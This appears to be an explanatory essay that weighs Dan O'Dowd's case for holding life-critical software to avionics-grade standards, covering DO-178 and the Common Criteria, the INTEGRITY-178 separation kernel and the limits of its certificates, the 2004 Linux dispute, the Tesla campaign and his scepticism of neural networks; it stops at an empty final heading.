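# Dan O'Dowd's case for safety-critical software standards and the INTEGRITY operating system

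## Green Hills Software and the two kinds of certification

Dan O'Dowd runs Green Hills Software, a private company in Santa Barbara, California, that he founded with Carl Rosenberg in 1982. It makes operating systems and programming tools for the computers inside machines such as aircraft, medical devices and cars. In January 2022 O'Dowd publicly launched the Dawn Project, a campaign to hold any software that can kill people to the standards of military and airliner systems. Its main target is Tesla, which sells its unfinished Full Self-Driving software to ordinary customers for use on public roads. O'Dowd cites Green Hills' INTEGRITY-178 as evidence that better software is possible. The company first sold this operating system for avionics (the electronics aboard aircraft) as INTEGRITY-178B.

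Green Hills Software (2008) says that INTEGRITY was first used in 1997, in US defense systems, and that the aircraft using it include the B-1B bomber, the F-16, F-22 and F-35 fighters, and the Boeing 787 airliner, in its flight controls. Carmakers buy the general INTEGRITY product, which is separate from INTEGRITY-178 and is not covered by its certificates. Green Hills would presumably benefit if regulators required this kind of software, so its claims need checking.

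Those claims rest on two certification systems that people often run together. DO-178 is about safety. The Common Criteria are about security.

### What a real-time operating system does

An operating system divides a computer's processor time, memory and devices among the programs that run on it. A real-time operating system has to do this on schedule. A program that adjusts an aircraft's elevator many times a second is useless if it runs late, even if its calculations are correct. The operating system therefore guarantees each program a slice of processor time, and it also gives each one a protected area of memory.

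Every program on the machine relies on those guarantees, so a bug in the operating system can affect all of them. If the scheduler hangs, every program stops. If the operating system lets one program write into another's memory, a fault in a trivial function can corrupt the autopilot's data, even if the autopilot's own code is correct.

Aircraft used to have some built-in protection from this because each function had its own computers. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. Newer aircraft run many critical functions on shared computers, so the operating system and the network have to keep those functions apart, even when the hardware fails at random. The operating system therefore needs to be at least as trustworthy as the most critical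 program it runs.

### How DO-178 works

DO-178 is the guidance aviation authorities use to judge airborne software. The American nonprofit RTCA, which now publishes it jointly with a European counterpart, issued the first version in 1982. Version B, a complete rewrite, followed in 1992 and version C in 2011. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) describe version C as an update rather than a substantial revision. An approval under version B, such as the one Green Hills says INTEGRITY first received in 2002, is therefore less outdated than its version suggests.

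The process starts with a safety assessment of the whole aircraft, which is done outside DO-178. Engineers ask what would happen if each function stopped working, worked wrongly or did something nobody intended. They sort the outcomes into five categories, from catastrophic to no effect. Each piece of software then gets a level, from A down to E, based on the worst outcome it could contribute to.

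Regulators' benchmark for catastrophic failures is a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby gives one explanation for that number. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10<sup>7</sup> hours in total, and each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece. If none of those 100 possible failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of at most about 1/(10<sup>7</sup> × 100), or 10<sup>-9</sup>, per hour.

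The level then determines how many objectives the developer has to meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code:

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives in version B | Objectives in version C | Test coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 66 | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 65 | 69 | Every decision |
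| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 57 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 28 | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The version B counts come from Rushby, and the version C counts come from Umer's *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an earlier NASA paper by Holloway, gives 63 rather than 62 for Level C of version C. The later breakdown by Holloway and Graydon supports 62, since it shows seven objectives added at Level B, and 69 minus 7 is 62.

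Most of the work concerns requirements. The developers write high-level requirements for what the aircraft needs from the software, then refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. Testers write their tests from the requirements, and the team records links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links must work in both directions. Code with no requirement behind it is either dead code, which the team should remove, or code that does something nobody asked for. Sometimes programmers find that they need a requirement that doesn't come from a higher-level one, called a "derived requirement". They must send it to the people doing the safety assessment, because it could introduce a new hazard.

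At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do much of the checking. Holloway and Graydon list ten checks that must be done independently starting at Level B, including whether the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Level B has only seven more objectives than Level C, but much of the extra burden is finding a second qualified person to do checks that the author could have signed off alone at Level C.

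The FAA approves people in the industry, known as designated engineering representatives, to review projects on its behalf, rather than sending its own engineers to follow every one. They review the plans, then the half-finished design and code, then the half-finished verification, and finally the complete evidence. Many of them work for the company under review. Rushby grants that this can look like a conflict of interest, but notes the counterargument that insiders know the system better and that the FAA gets far more reviewers this way.

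The FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, because many hazards come from interactions between parts that work well separately. A "Level A" operating system is one whose evidence has supported the approval of a larger system. The supplier can reuse that evidence in another aircraft program, but the next aircraft maker still has to show that all the parts work together.

DO-178 does not require teams to work in a particular order. Umer describes a Level A project that ran in short, repeated cycles, as is common in commercial software, and reports 76% less effort per requirement than in a comparable project that followed the traditional sequence. The figure comes from one pair of projects, so it may not hold for others. Still, the project is evidence against the idea that Level A forces a team to write every requirement before any code.

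### Testing one decision at Level A

The Level A coverage rule is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, may deploy only if the pilot has selected reverse (A) and either the landing gear is carrying weight (B) or the wheels are spinning (C). In code, the decision is "A and (B or C)".

Three conditions can combine in eight ways. MC/DC needs only enough tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself while the others stay fixed, and here four will do:

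| Test | A: reverse selected | B: weight on gear | C: wheels spinning | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Deploy |
| 2 | False | True | False | Stay shut |
| 3 | True | False | False | Stay shut |
| 4 | True | False | True | Deploy |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, and the result changes in each case. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC typically needs about eleven tests.

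The Level B rule requires only that the decision come out true in one test and false in another, so tests 1 and 2 would satisfy it. If a programmer had typed "not C" in place of "C", the code would pass both of those tests but fail test 3.

MC/DC can still miss errors. If the programmer had written "exactly one of B and C" where the requirement was "B or C", all four tests would pass with complete coverage, because none of them makes B and C both true. The tests must come from the requirements, but coverage is measured on the code, so MC/DC also forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code and reveals code that no test can reach. Rushby thinks part of MC/DC's value may lie in these effects.

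There is an oddity in all this. The safety target is a failure rate, but DO-178 objectives are about correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should add up to one failure in a billion hours. Rushby bridges the gap with a simple bound:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect sets the last term to 1, so DO-178 would have to reduce the chance of any dangerous flaw to about 10<sup>-9</sup>. Rushby doubts that it does. Known incidents suggest that the real failure rate may be around 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour or worse. If extensive testing of whole aircraft holds the last term to 10<sup>-3</sup>, then software developed to DO-178 Level A has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous flaw. That would be very good for software, though far from perfect. These numbers are rough, and Rushby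 admits to taking shortcuts in deriving them.

### How the Common Criteria work

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, from smart cards to operating systems. In *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues compared the Common Criteria with DO-178C by studying both standards and interviewing 18 people who work with them.

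An evaluation begins with a security target, a document in which the vendor defines the product and the security requirements it is supposed to meet. Many kinds of product already have a protection profile, which is a standard set of requirements that any vendor can use. The profile for web browsers, for example, covers how they handle cookies and delete browsing data. The vendor gives a testing laboratory the security target and evidence that the product meets it. The laboratory checks the evidence against the target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A separate body oversees the laboratories.

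The Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL, runs from 1 to 7 and measures how deep this examination went. For example, to check that the finished product matches its design, EAL2 requires only an informal description of the design, while EAL7 requires a formal specification written in precise mathematical notation.

The EAL does not measure how many threats the evaluation covered. One vendor could write a target with a single modest claim, such as that a device erases its encryption keys on command, and have it evaluated at EAL6. A rival's EAL4 target might cover logins, access rights, encryption and audit logs. The first product would have the higher number, but the second might well be more useful against an attacker. The EAL6+ on INTEGRITY-178B's 2008 certificate (the plus sign marks requirements beyond the standard set for that level) therefore means little until one knows what the evaluators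 examined. They examined the system's ability to keep programs in sealed partitions.

The laboratories are private companies, and the vendor chooses among them. Critics cited by Ferreira and colleagues say this rewards laboratories for being cheap, quick and undemanding. The United States has since tightened other rules. It accepts an evaluation only if the product conforms strictly to an approved protection profile, which sets the depth of examination instead of letting the vendor choose it.

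### Accidents, attackers and requirements

A DO-178 level, such as Level A, is based on the harm a failure could do, which determines the amount of checking required. An EAL, such as EAL6, records the amount of checking regardless of the potential harm.

The two systems also guard against different problems. DO-178 addresses accidental faults, such as a coding mistake or a sensor reading outside its normal range. It makes sense to measure these in failures per billion hours because nobody is searching for the one input that breaks the system, as an attacker would. Someone who knows where a flaw is can trigger it on the first attempt, even if chance would expose it only once in a thousand years, so a Level A approval is weak evidence that a system can resist hacking. A security certificate is also weak evidence of safety. An operating system that freezes could still meet a security target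 that promised only secrecy, because it leaks no secrets, but a freeze in flight might kill everyone aboard.

Neither system tests whether the requirements are sound. In the thrust reverser example, if the software accepts either weight on the landing gear or spinning wheels, one faulty wheel sensor could allow the reversers to deploy in the air. Requiring both could leave a pilot without reverse thrust on a wet runway, where the wheels may slide without turning. Choosing between these rules takes knowledge of aircraft and runways, and code that perfectly implemented the wrong one would pass every Level A test. Similarly, a product can pass a Common Criteria evaluation without any defense against a threat that is missing from its security target.

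Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. Rushby also wrote, in 2011, that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software. That was before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

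DO-178 can treat correct software as safe software only because a separate safety process covers the requirements. Holloway and Graydon say this explicitly, and warn that adopting DO-178C alone would not work well in industries where software developers usually write their own requirements.

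## O'Dowd's argument: software that must never fail

O'Dowd has been making roughly the same argument since 2004, first about weapons and later about cars and power grids. He gave a long version of it on a technology podcast on 19 August 2026, recorded in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 884 transcript* (2026). Laid out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Companies write most commercial software to get it out first and fix the bugs later. O'Dowd doesn't mind this for phones and desktop computers.
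2. The same software now runs power grids, hospitals, water plants and cars. Nobody told the people who wrote it that a mistake could kill someone.
3. Connecting these systems to the internet lets one flaw do mass harm. An attacker who finds a bug in one car can use it on every car with the same software, and one who wrecks enough generators and transformers can black out the country for months.
4. Software that never fails, and that nobody can hack, already exists. Green Hills and others have built it for nuclear bombers, fighters and airliners.
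5. So the same standards should apply wherever lives depend on code.

The first two premises are fairly uncontroversial. In *Dan O'Dowd is the billionaire who says our cars & infrastructure are horribly vulnerable*, a Forbes article written after a long interview, Templeton (2022) found little dispute among security researchers that many important systems have serious flaws. Templeton was puzzled about why the world works at all with so many of them. O'Dowd answers that the attackers are waiting for a signal, and he relies on public warnings from the heads of the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA).

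Even if premise 4 is true, which some experts doubt, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The methods that worked for an operating system must also work for the software of a car or a power grid, and the result must be worth the money. O'Dowd admits that the cost would be huge, since utilities have trillions of dollars invested in systems whose software they would have to redo. When he met them, they told him they already complied with every regulation. He replies that a long blackout would bring mass starvation within weeks, so the country has to pay.

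### The Linux dispute of 2004

O'Dowd made an early version of the argument about Linux, a free operating system that programmers worldwide develop in the open. In a speech to a defense industry forum on 8 April 2004, he said that the US military should not use Linux in weapons or military networks. He argued that because anyone can offer code to Linux, foreign agents could contribute hidden malicious code under false names.

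Linux's defenders replied that with so many people reading the code, someone would notice. In Green Hills Software's *Using Linux Software in Defense Systems Violates Every Principle of Security* (2004), O'Dowd countered with the example of Ken Thompson, the original developer of Unix, who hid a back door in the operating system and revealed it 14 years later. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't write yourself.

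That moral applies just as well to code from Green Hills. In *Insecurity Threat*, the open-source advocate Eric Raymond pointed out to Searls that nothing stops an employee of a closed-source company from doing what Thompson did. He said he would rather bribe such an employee than send a malicious patch to an open-source project, because he would be less likely to get caught.

O'Dowd followed the speech with a series of white papers. In the first, on 19 April, he demanded two certifications before Linux could control critical defense systems: DO-178B Level A for reliability and EAL7, the top of the Common Criteria scale, for security. According to Green Hills Software (2004), Linux had then reached only EAL2, while Windows had reached EAL4. O'Dowd claimed that an EAL7 evaluation would stop a saboteur on the development team, because it requires a mathematical proof that nobody has compromised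 the software.

Victor Yodaiken, who ran a company selling a real-time version of Linux, objected in *Thoughts on secure operating systems* (2004) that even EAL7 required only a "semi-formal" description of the low-level design, so it could not prove that the finished code matched the specification. No operating system was publicly known to have reached EAL7. Green Hills was trying for EAL6, against a specification with no real-time requirements. The evaluation therefore would not have covered whether an attacker could flood the system with work until it missed its deadlines.

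Yodaiken was right about the level, since INTEGRITY-178B was certified four years later at EAL6+. O'Dowd was asking for Linux to be held to a higher standard than INTEGRITY, although he had told a reporter that he would be happy if officials would "hold Linux to the same standard they hold us to", according to CRN's *Real-Time OS Vendor Slams Linux As Soft On Defense*.

O'Dowd had good support for his underlying worry, though. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University and Cynthia Irvine of the Naval Postgraduate School, two prominent security researchers, told the trade newspaper EE Times that developers were putting Linux into military systems where it didn't belong (Murray, 2004). Spafford thought Windows and Solaris were unsuitable for such systems too, and he doubted that volunteers reading Linux code would have the training to spot a subtle planted flaw. This is an argument against general-purpose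 operating systems, open or closed, and it is better than the one about Russian and Chinese programmers.

The later white papers added two points that O'Dowd still relies on. The first is that patching comes too late, because a foreign intelligence service that breaks into a system will install its own back door, which remains after the original flaw is fixed. O'Dowd therefore wanted defense systems "that never need to be patched" (Green Hills Software, May 2004).

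O'Dowd also argues that nobody can add this kind of security to software afterwards. In a Green Hills Software (2004) announcement of the paper "Linux Security: Unfit for Retrofit", he put the cost of a thorough security evaluation at more than $1,000 per line of source code, or more than $1 billion per million lines. He used this figure to argue against Linux, but it also raises doubt that anyone could afford to rebuild every important system his way.

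Green Hills' products suggest a cheaper alternative, in which only a small core has to meet the high standard. By November 2004 the company was selling a way to run Linux applications on top of its own operating system. *GHS swallows bitter Linux pill* (Kingman, 2004) treated this as a climbdown, but it needn't have been one. If the expensive Green Hills system keeps Linux in a sealed partition, a Linux crash can't bring down anything else. This works well for keeping a car's music player from interfering with its brakes, but it helps much less when the complicated, untrusted program is driving the car.

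### From weapons to cars and power grids

In January 2022 O'Dowd launched the Dawn Project by personally paying for a full-page advertisement in The New York Times, headed "Don't be a Tesla Crash Test Dummy". The Dawn Project demanded a ban on unsafe software in "safety critical systems", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk 'trash'-talks software CEO's Full Self-Driving slam*. In 2004 O'Dowd had mostly warned of saboteurs, but the advertisement was about ordinary bad engineering in a product that customers were already using.

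Two years later, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. O'Dowd responded in International Policy Digest with *Cyberattack Nightmare Looms Due to Software Flaws*. He accepted that the bug was an accident, but asked what a deliberate attack might do if one company's mistake could cause so much damage. He thought attackers might cut off power, change the chemical balance of drinking water or disable hospitals, possibly causing millions of casualties. The CrowdStrike failure is good evidence that the effects of one mistake can spread very far through shared software, but weaker evidence for the casualty estimate, which assumes that attackers could also keep essential services down for a long time.

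The podcast host asked O'Dowd why he spends so much effort on Tesla if the power grid is the worst danger. He answered that breaking into a power grid to prove it insecure would be a crime, but anyone can buy a Tesla and film what it does. This is a sensible reason to use Tesla as a demonstration. However, a video of a car passing a stopped school bus is evidence that the car drives badly, not that someone can hack it, and neither flaw is much evidence about the grid.

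O'Dowd named DO-178 for defense systems in 2004, but he does not appear to have asked for DO-178 itself to apply to cars or power grids. In the 2024 article he asked for "nuclear-grade" software and the standards used for nuclear systems, without saying which ones, and he was no more specific in the 2026 interview.

In 2021, Dan O'Dowd's company, Green Hills Software, suggested adapting DO-178B's levels, which rank software by the harm a failure could do, to any software where safety or security matters. It made the proposal in its *Position Paper on Standards and Guidelines to Enhance Software Supply Chain Security*, submitted to the US standards agency NIST under the name of Robert O'Dowd, a business strategist at the firm. The paper listed power, water and transportation among the sectors to assess, and argued that vendors should not have the final say on how critical their own products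 are. But it did not propose all the Level A objectives.

For cars, Green Hills advertises certification to ISO 26262, the car industry's own safety standard. So "the same standards" could mean several different things, and a regulator would have to choose one, because nobody can inspect a product for being "nuclear-grade."

### The Dawn methodology

O'Dowd calls his way of writing software the Dawn methodology and says he has worked on it for 50 years. He described parts of it in the August 2026 interview.

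Green Hills writes its critical code in a restricted subset of C, a programming language from the 1970s that is still common in operating systems. C doesn't define the result of some operations, such as reading past the end of a list, so the result may differ from one machine to the next. The company's rules ban such operations, and it is working on a new language in which everything has a definite meaning.

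The rules also restrict memcpy, C's standard function for copying memory. It copies as many bytes as the programmer asks for, without checking that they fit in the destination. Any excess bytes overwrite adjacent memory, and attackers have long used this to take over programs. O'Dowd and five or six experienced colleagues sometimes allow a Green Hills programmer to use memcpy, but only if the programmer shows them that the copy is safe and that there is no other way to do the job.

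O'Dowd says that he has looked at the same piece of code 100 times to check it, and that the company writes millions of test programs. He puts the cost at "thousands of dollars per line". In 2004 he quoted $500 to $1,000 per line for review, but the newer figure may cover more of the work.

Part of the argument deals with race conditions, bugs in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first. Suppose two tasks write to the same place in memory, and the program works only if the second task's value is there at the end. The second task nearly always writes last, but one time in a million, something delays the first task, which then overwrites the right value with the wrong one. A laboratory that ran the program 100,000 times would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure.

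Green Hills instead logs the writes and searches the logs for pairs so close together that nothing guarantees their order. One normal run can expose a bug that has never caused a failure. O'Dowd's example is a fault that appears only in Alaska at 50 below zero. If the cold only delays one of the tasks, the search should find the bug in logs from a warm laboratory. It will miss the bug if the cold triggers code that never ran in the laboratory, because the logs won't contain that code's writes.

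These practices sound good, but the full Dawn methodology does not seem to have been published. O'Dowd says it has about 50 different approaches, and he has described only a handful in public. Outsiders can't easily judge it by its results either, because, as Templeton noted, many of the customers work on secret projects and can't or won't talk about them. It is therefore hard to tell how much of INTEGRITY's reliability comes from the special rules and how much from spending a fortune on a small program with a narrow job. A government also couldn't simply require the methodology, because competitors have no document they can buy and follow, as they do with DO-178.

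O'Dowd's account of the Ada programming language suggests why he wants compulsory standards. The Defense Department promoted Ada, which he considers better defined than C. But over about 20 years contractors moved away from Ada, because universities taught C and programmers who already knew C were cheaper to hire. If cost decided the choice even in military projects, power companies are unlikely to adopt a more expensive option voluntarily.

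### What O'Dowd thinks of AI

In 2022 O'Dowd told Templeton that critical systems should not be allowed to use opaque neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Their developers don't fully understand how they work, and fix a mistake by adding training data until the mistake goes away. O'Dowd argues that testing can improve such a system but can never prove it safe or secure.

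Templeton likes to ask people to choose between a system they can explain and an opaque one that is twice as safe in tests. O'Dowd would choose the first. If the tests are accurate, that means accepting twice as many accidents. His choice makes more sense if the tests miss rare situations, or if an attacker could find an input that makes the network fail. So the disagreement is largely about how much to trust test results.

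O'Dowd's own plan for self-driving cars relied on conventional code, with cars and roadside equipment sending each other information. Templeton thought this old-fashioned. He pointed out that about a sixth of insurance claims come from collisions with deer, which don't carry transmitters, so a car that can handle deer must already be very good at using its own sensors.

Green Hills Software takes a more accommodating position than its founder. *Green Hills Platforms for Automotive* acknowledges that the car industry's traditional methods can't validate neural networks, but offers carmakers a way to use these networks. A conventional program checks whether the network's output is plausible, and when the two disagree, a separate function decides what the car does. The protection this gives depends on the checker. It might easily reject a command to steer off the road, but it would need a separate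 way of detecting pedestrians to catch the network missing one.

O'Dowd said in August 2026 that Green Hills doesn't use AI to write code because AI is too erratic for work that has to be right every time. He was also unimpressed by AI as a way of finding flaws in existing software. He said people had reported 48,000 security flaws to the US National Vulnerability Database in the previous year, while Anthropic's Mythos model had submitted perhaps 20 to 50, which would be at most about 0.1% of that number.

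This is a poor comparison because it sets one model against all the world's security researchers and assumes that they weren't using AI themselves. If a researcher used an AI model to find a critical flaw in software that runs millions of websites, O'Dowd would count it as one of tens of thousands of flaws found by humans, with the same weight as a bug in an obscure app.

O'Dowd's better point is that a defender has to fix nearly all of a program's flaws, while an attacker needs only one. He said it would matter if AI could find 98% of the flaws, or maybe even half. Until AI can find nearly all of them, better bug-finding could make old software more dangerous, which would strengthen his case for replacing it.

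### The conflict of interest

O'Dowd has reportedly said that automotive software makes up about 40% of Green Hills' business. The company supplied software for BMW's electric iX, a rival to Tesla's Model X. In *NYT Ad Claims FSD Beta Would Kill Millions*, Mihalascu (2022) thought this alone was enough to discredit the advertisement. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called Green Hills' software "a pile of trash" and agreed with a comment that critics of Full Self-Driving (FSD) always have a financial interest in a competing product.

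O'Dowd told Business Insider that Green Hills makes no self-driving software and that he has no financial interest in FSD. The first claim seems true but narrow, since the company sells operating systems and tools to people who do make such software. When pressed in a video interview, O'Dowd first denied having a financial interest and then conceded that "we're a competitor in a moderate way", according to Tesla North's *CEO Who Targeted Tesla in NYT Ad Admits to Having ‘Financial Interest’* (2022). The Dawn Project is not a nonprofit and planned to charge for its services, though Templeton was convinced that it was not a scheme to make money.

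In his other defense, O'Dowd told Fox Business that competitors are the best source of information about a product, because they take it apart and will tell you what is wrong with it. This argument has some merit. Competitors have a reason to exaggerate, but they also have a reason to look for real faults and the knowledge to find them. And O'Dowd has not always promoted only his own products; in 2004 he named operating systems from two rivals, LynuxWorks and Wind River, as secure alternatives to Linux.

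Most of O'Dowd's argument doesn't depend on his honesty. Spafford and Irvine reached similar conclusions about general-purpose operating systems while working at universities, and anyone can watch a video of a car running a stop sign. Yodaiken also had a competing product to sell, yet he was right that Green Hills was aiming for EAL6. O'Dowd's motive matters more where he is the main source. For instance, he told Fox Business that Tesla built its original Autopilot with Green Hills software and that he backed away from the project because he doubted it would work. Fox could not confirm this account. The same caution applies to his claims about an unpublished method and secret customers, and to his claim that nobody has ever hacked his software.

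## What the INTEGRITY certificates show and what they leave out

INTEGRITY-178 is a separation kernel, a small operating system core that makes one computer behave like several separate computers connected by only a few known wires. Rushby proposed separation kernels in 1981, long before he wrote about aircraft certification.

### How the kernel keeps programs apart

The system architect, the engineer who puts a system together, starts by writing a configuration file. The file divides the computer into partitions and gives each one its programs, memory and devices. It also lists the channels through which partitions may communicate and when each partition gets the processor. Green Hills Software (2008) states in the security target for INTEGRITY-178 that no program can reallocate shared resources once the system is running.

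Suppose a cockpit computer has three partitions: flight control, a maintenance log and a network connection. The file gives flight control 10 of every 20 milliseconds and each of the others 5. Flight control may write to the log, but not the reverse. If the network program gets stuck in a loop, it wastes only its own 5 milliseconds. If it tries to write into flight control's memory, the processor's protection hardware blocks the attempt.

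A program that wants anything outside its own memory has to ask the kernel. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (2010), explain how the kernel should decide. They wrote the SKPP, the US government's 2007 security requirements for separation kernels. Their original rule demanded two permissions:

allowed(program, resource, mode) = (the program may use the resource in that mode) AND (its partition may use the resource's partition in that mode)

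If the kernel checks both the long list of read and write permissions for individual programs and the short list for partitions, the short list can catch an architect's mistake in the long one. Some vendors wanted to use only one of the checks, and the final SKPP allowed this. A kernel can therefore work perfectly and still enforce a bad configuration.

The design is attractive because it keeps most software outside the kernel. In INTEGRITY-178, even the networking software and the file system run in ordinary partitions, according to Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview*. The Tech Tribune's *Trump's 'Unhackable' Phone Brought To Light* puts the operating system at only 10,000 lines of code. Experts can check 10,000 lines far more thoroughly than millions, and if the kernel works, a fault in the unchecked code outside it stays in its own partition.

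The kernel does not make the unchecked programs any more correct. If a navigation program calculates the wrong position and sends it to the autopilot through a permitted channel, the kernel will still deliver it on time.

### The 2008 evaluation

In *An interview with Green Hills Software's CTO David Kleidermacher* (Schnakenburg, 2009), Kleidermacher said that the F-22 and F-35 fighter programs prompted the security evaluation. It began in 2005 and cost "millions of dollars", some of which the government paid. SAIC, a private testing laboratory in Maryland, did most of the work. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the government body that oversees such laboratories, published the results in its *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008).

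Green Hills' automated tests recorded which parts of the code they reached, so the company could check that they exercised every instruction and every branch. SAIC installed the system, ran all the tests and read their source code. The little testing it added was mostly of the configuration tools, which was reasonable because a confusing tool could lead an architect to open the wrong channel.

SAIC had also prepared the security target for Green Hills, so the laboratory evaluated claims it had written up itself. This is less of a concern because the target mostly repeats requirements from the SKPP.

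The best evidence came from the NSA, which has some of the world's most capable hackers and had no product to sell. Its team got INTEGRITY's source code and attacked the system with both standard tools and the agency's own. The team finished its tests in August 2008 and concluded that INTEGRITY could resist an attacker with "high attack potential", the top category in the Common Criteria.

Green Hills also had to supply a mathematical proof that the kernel satisfied its security policy, which defines where information may flow. Kleidermacher said this meant that "every line of kernel code has been mathematically analyzed" and that the company could essentially say the product had no defects. But a kernel could satisfy that policy and still give a program the wrong time.

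### The limits of the result

NIAP's result applied to one version of the software on one circuit board with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. Green Hills could extend it to other boards by showing that its changes did no harm. CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2009) describes one such extension, for the F-35's cockpit display. Green Hills submitted an analysis of the changes on 9 July, and officials classified them as minor and approved them on 31 July. Green Hills' press office listed this as the company's second EAL6+ certification. The approval may well have been sound, but it followed a three-week review of Green Hills' analysis, not a second evaluation on the scale of the first.

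The evaluated product had no device drivers (the programs that operate hardware such as displays and network cards), so the evaluators did not examine any. A customer can put a driver in a partition, where the kernel contains it like any other program. But some drivers run partly in privileged mode, with the same powers as the kernel, and a bug in one of those could break the separation between partitions.

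NIAP also assumed that the computer was physically secure and that anyone whose work affected its security was trustworthy. These assumptions are normal, but they exclude the threat of a disloyal engineer at the customer's site, and O'Dowd's case against Linux was largely about disloyal programmers.

Covert channels are a subtler problem. A program in a secret partition with no permitted channel to a public one might still signal to it by making the kernel do something slow just before the program's turn ends, so that the public partition starts slightly late. A late start could mean 1 and an on-time start 0. INTEGRITY-178 can eliminate most such channels and slow the rest to any desired rate, but the computer then runs less efficiently. Customers who needed exact limits had to do further analysis, using information that Green Hills did not include in its normal documentation.

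In January 2011 NIAP certified a newer version on the same model of board. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) states the limits more explicitly. The evaluators had left the processor's L2 cache, a store of fast memory, switched off. NIAP expected some customers to turn it on for speed and warned that doing so could have "serious implications" for security.

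The 2008 and 2011 reports also differ on whether the system's security depends on the other devices plugged into the same bus, the shared connection between circuit boards. In 2008 NIAP wrote that it did not. In 2011 it wrote that customers might have to trust some of those devices because of how the bus hardware worked, presumably meaning that they can reach memory without going through the processor. The board had not changed, so NIAP seems to have missed or left out a real limitation in the first report, even after three years of work and an NSA attack.

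### Where "EAL6+" came from

In November 2008 Green Hills announced the world's first EAL6+ certification of an operating system. But NIAP had written that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level". It did meet High Robustness, the SKPP's own class for systems facing capable and well-funded attackers.

The confusion began with how Levin and colleagues wrote the SKPP. They started with the requirements for EAL6 and added some from EAL7, such as testing down to the source code, which alone would have made it EAL6+. But they also wrote many new requirements for things the Common Criteria did not cover, such as the hardware and a secure start-up. Nobody at the NSA had checked whether the result still counted as EAL6 with additions, so the SKPP disclaims any EAL.

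NIAP nevertheless printed "EAL6+, High Robustness" on Green Hills' certificate. When Levin and colleagues asked why, NIAP answered that the security target "covers the intent of all EAL6 and some EAL7 requirements". They found this unsatisfactory because NIAP had not explained how it converted the new requirements into an EAL. Their team leader, Cynthia Irvine, had warned about Linux in military systems in 2004, so they were hardly hostile to the idea of high security. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) also reads "EAL 6+, High Robustness", although the accompanying report again rules out any EAL.

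In 2009, a manager at Green Hills's rival Wind River said that INTEGRITY-178 did not have EAL6+. Green Hills Software (2009) pointed to the certificate and demanded an apology. It was right about the certificate, but it also claimed that High Robustness was much harder than EAL7 because the government had added 133 requirements of its own. Kleidermacher had been more careful that February, saying that the evaluation left out a couple of EAL7 requirements and that "EAL6 augmented and extended" would be a more accurate name. "High Robustness" is the safest description, though "EAL6+" was the government's wording and not Green Hills's invention.

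### Why the NSA withdrew the SKPP

The NSA withdrew the SKPP later in 2011. NSA officials cited problems with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commodity platforms, meaning mass-market computers. The evaluated board had one processor, with its L2 cache turned off. A workstation has several processors sharing memory, a graphics chip and built-in software from many suppliers. Each of these could let a program get around the partitions, and someone would have to repeat the analysis whenever a supplier changed a part.

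According to Aviation Today, the NSA still called separation kernels "sound design choices for security-critical systems", but it wanted to judge whole systems instead of certifying operating systems by themselves. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence of a flaw in INTEGRITY-178. It does raise a difficulty for O'Dowd's larger argument that the country should rebuild its power grid to this kind of standard, because the NSA struggled to extend the standard from a small circuit board to a workstation.

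In 2020 Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a German company that sells a competing operating system, told Aviation Today that as far as SYSGO knew, nobody had maintained the SKPP certificates since 2011, so any vulnerability discovered after that would remain in the certified versions. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called this "technically correct" but irrelevant. He said nobody had published a vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178, and that Green Hills gave up-to-date evidence at the same level as the SKPP to customers who needed it.

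Jastroch made the stronger argument about the certificates. The 2008 certificate expired in July 2012, according to *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, an entry in the sec-certs database of security certificates. Green Hills still advertises EAL6+ for INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, its current version for multicore processors, but NIAP evaluated a different version.

However, Green Hills has more recent evidence in its favor. A Collins Aerospace combat training system that runs on INTEGRITY-178 has met the NSA's "Raise the Bar" standards for equipment that passes data between security levels. The approval covers the whole system, as the NSA now prefers.

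### Published vulnerabilities

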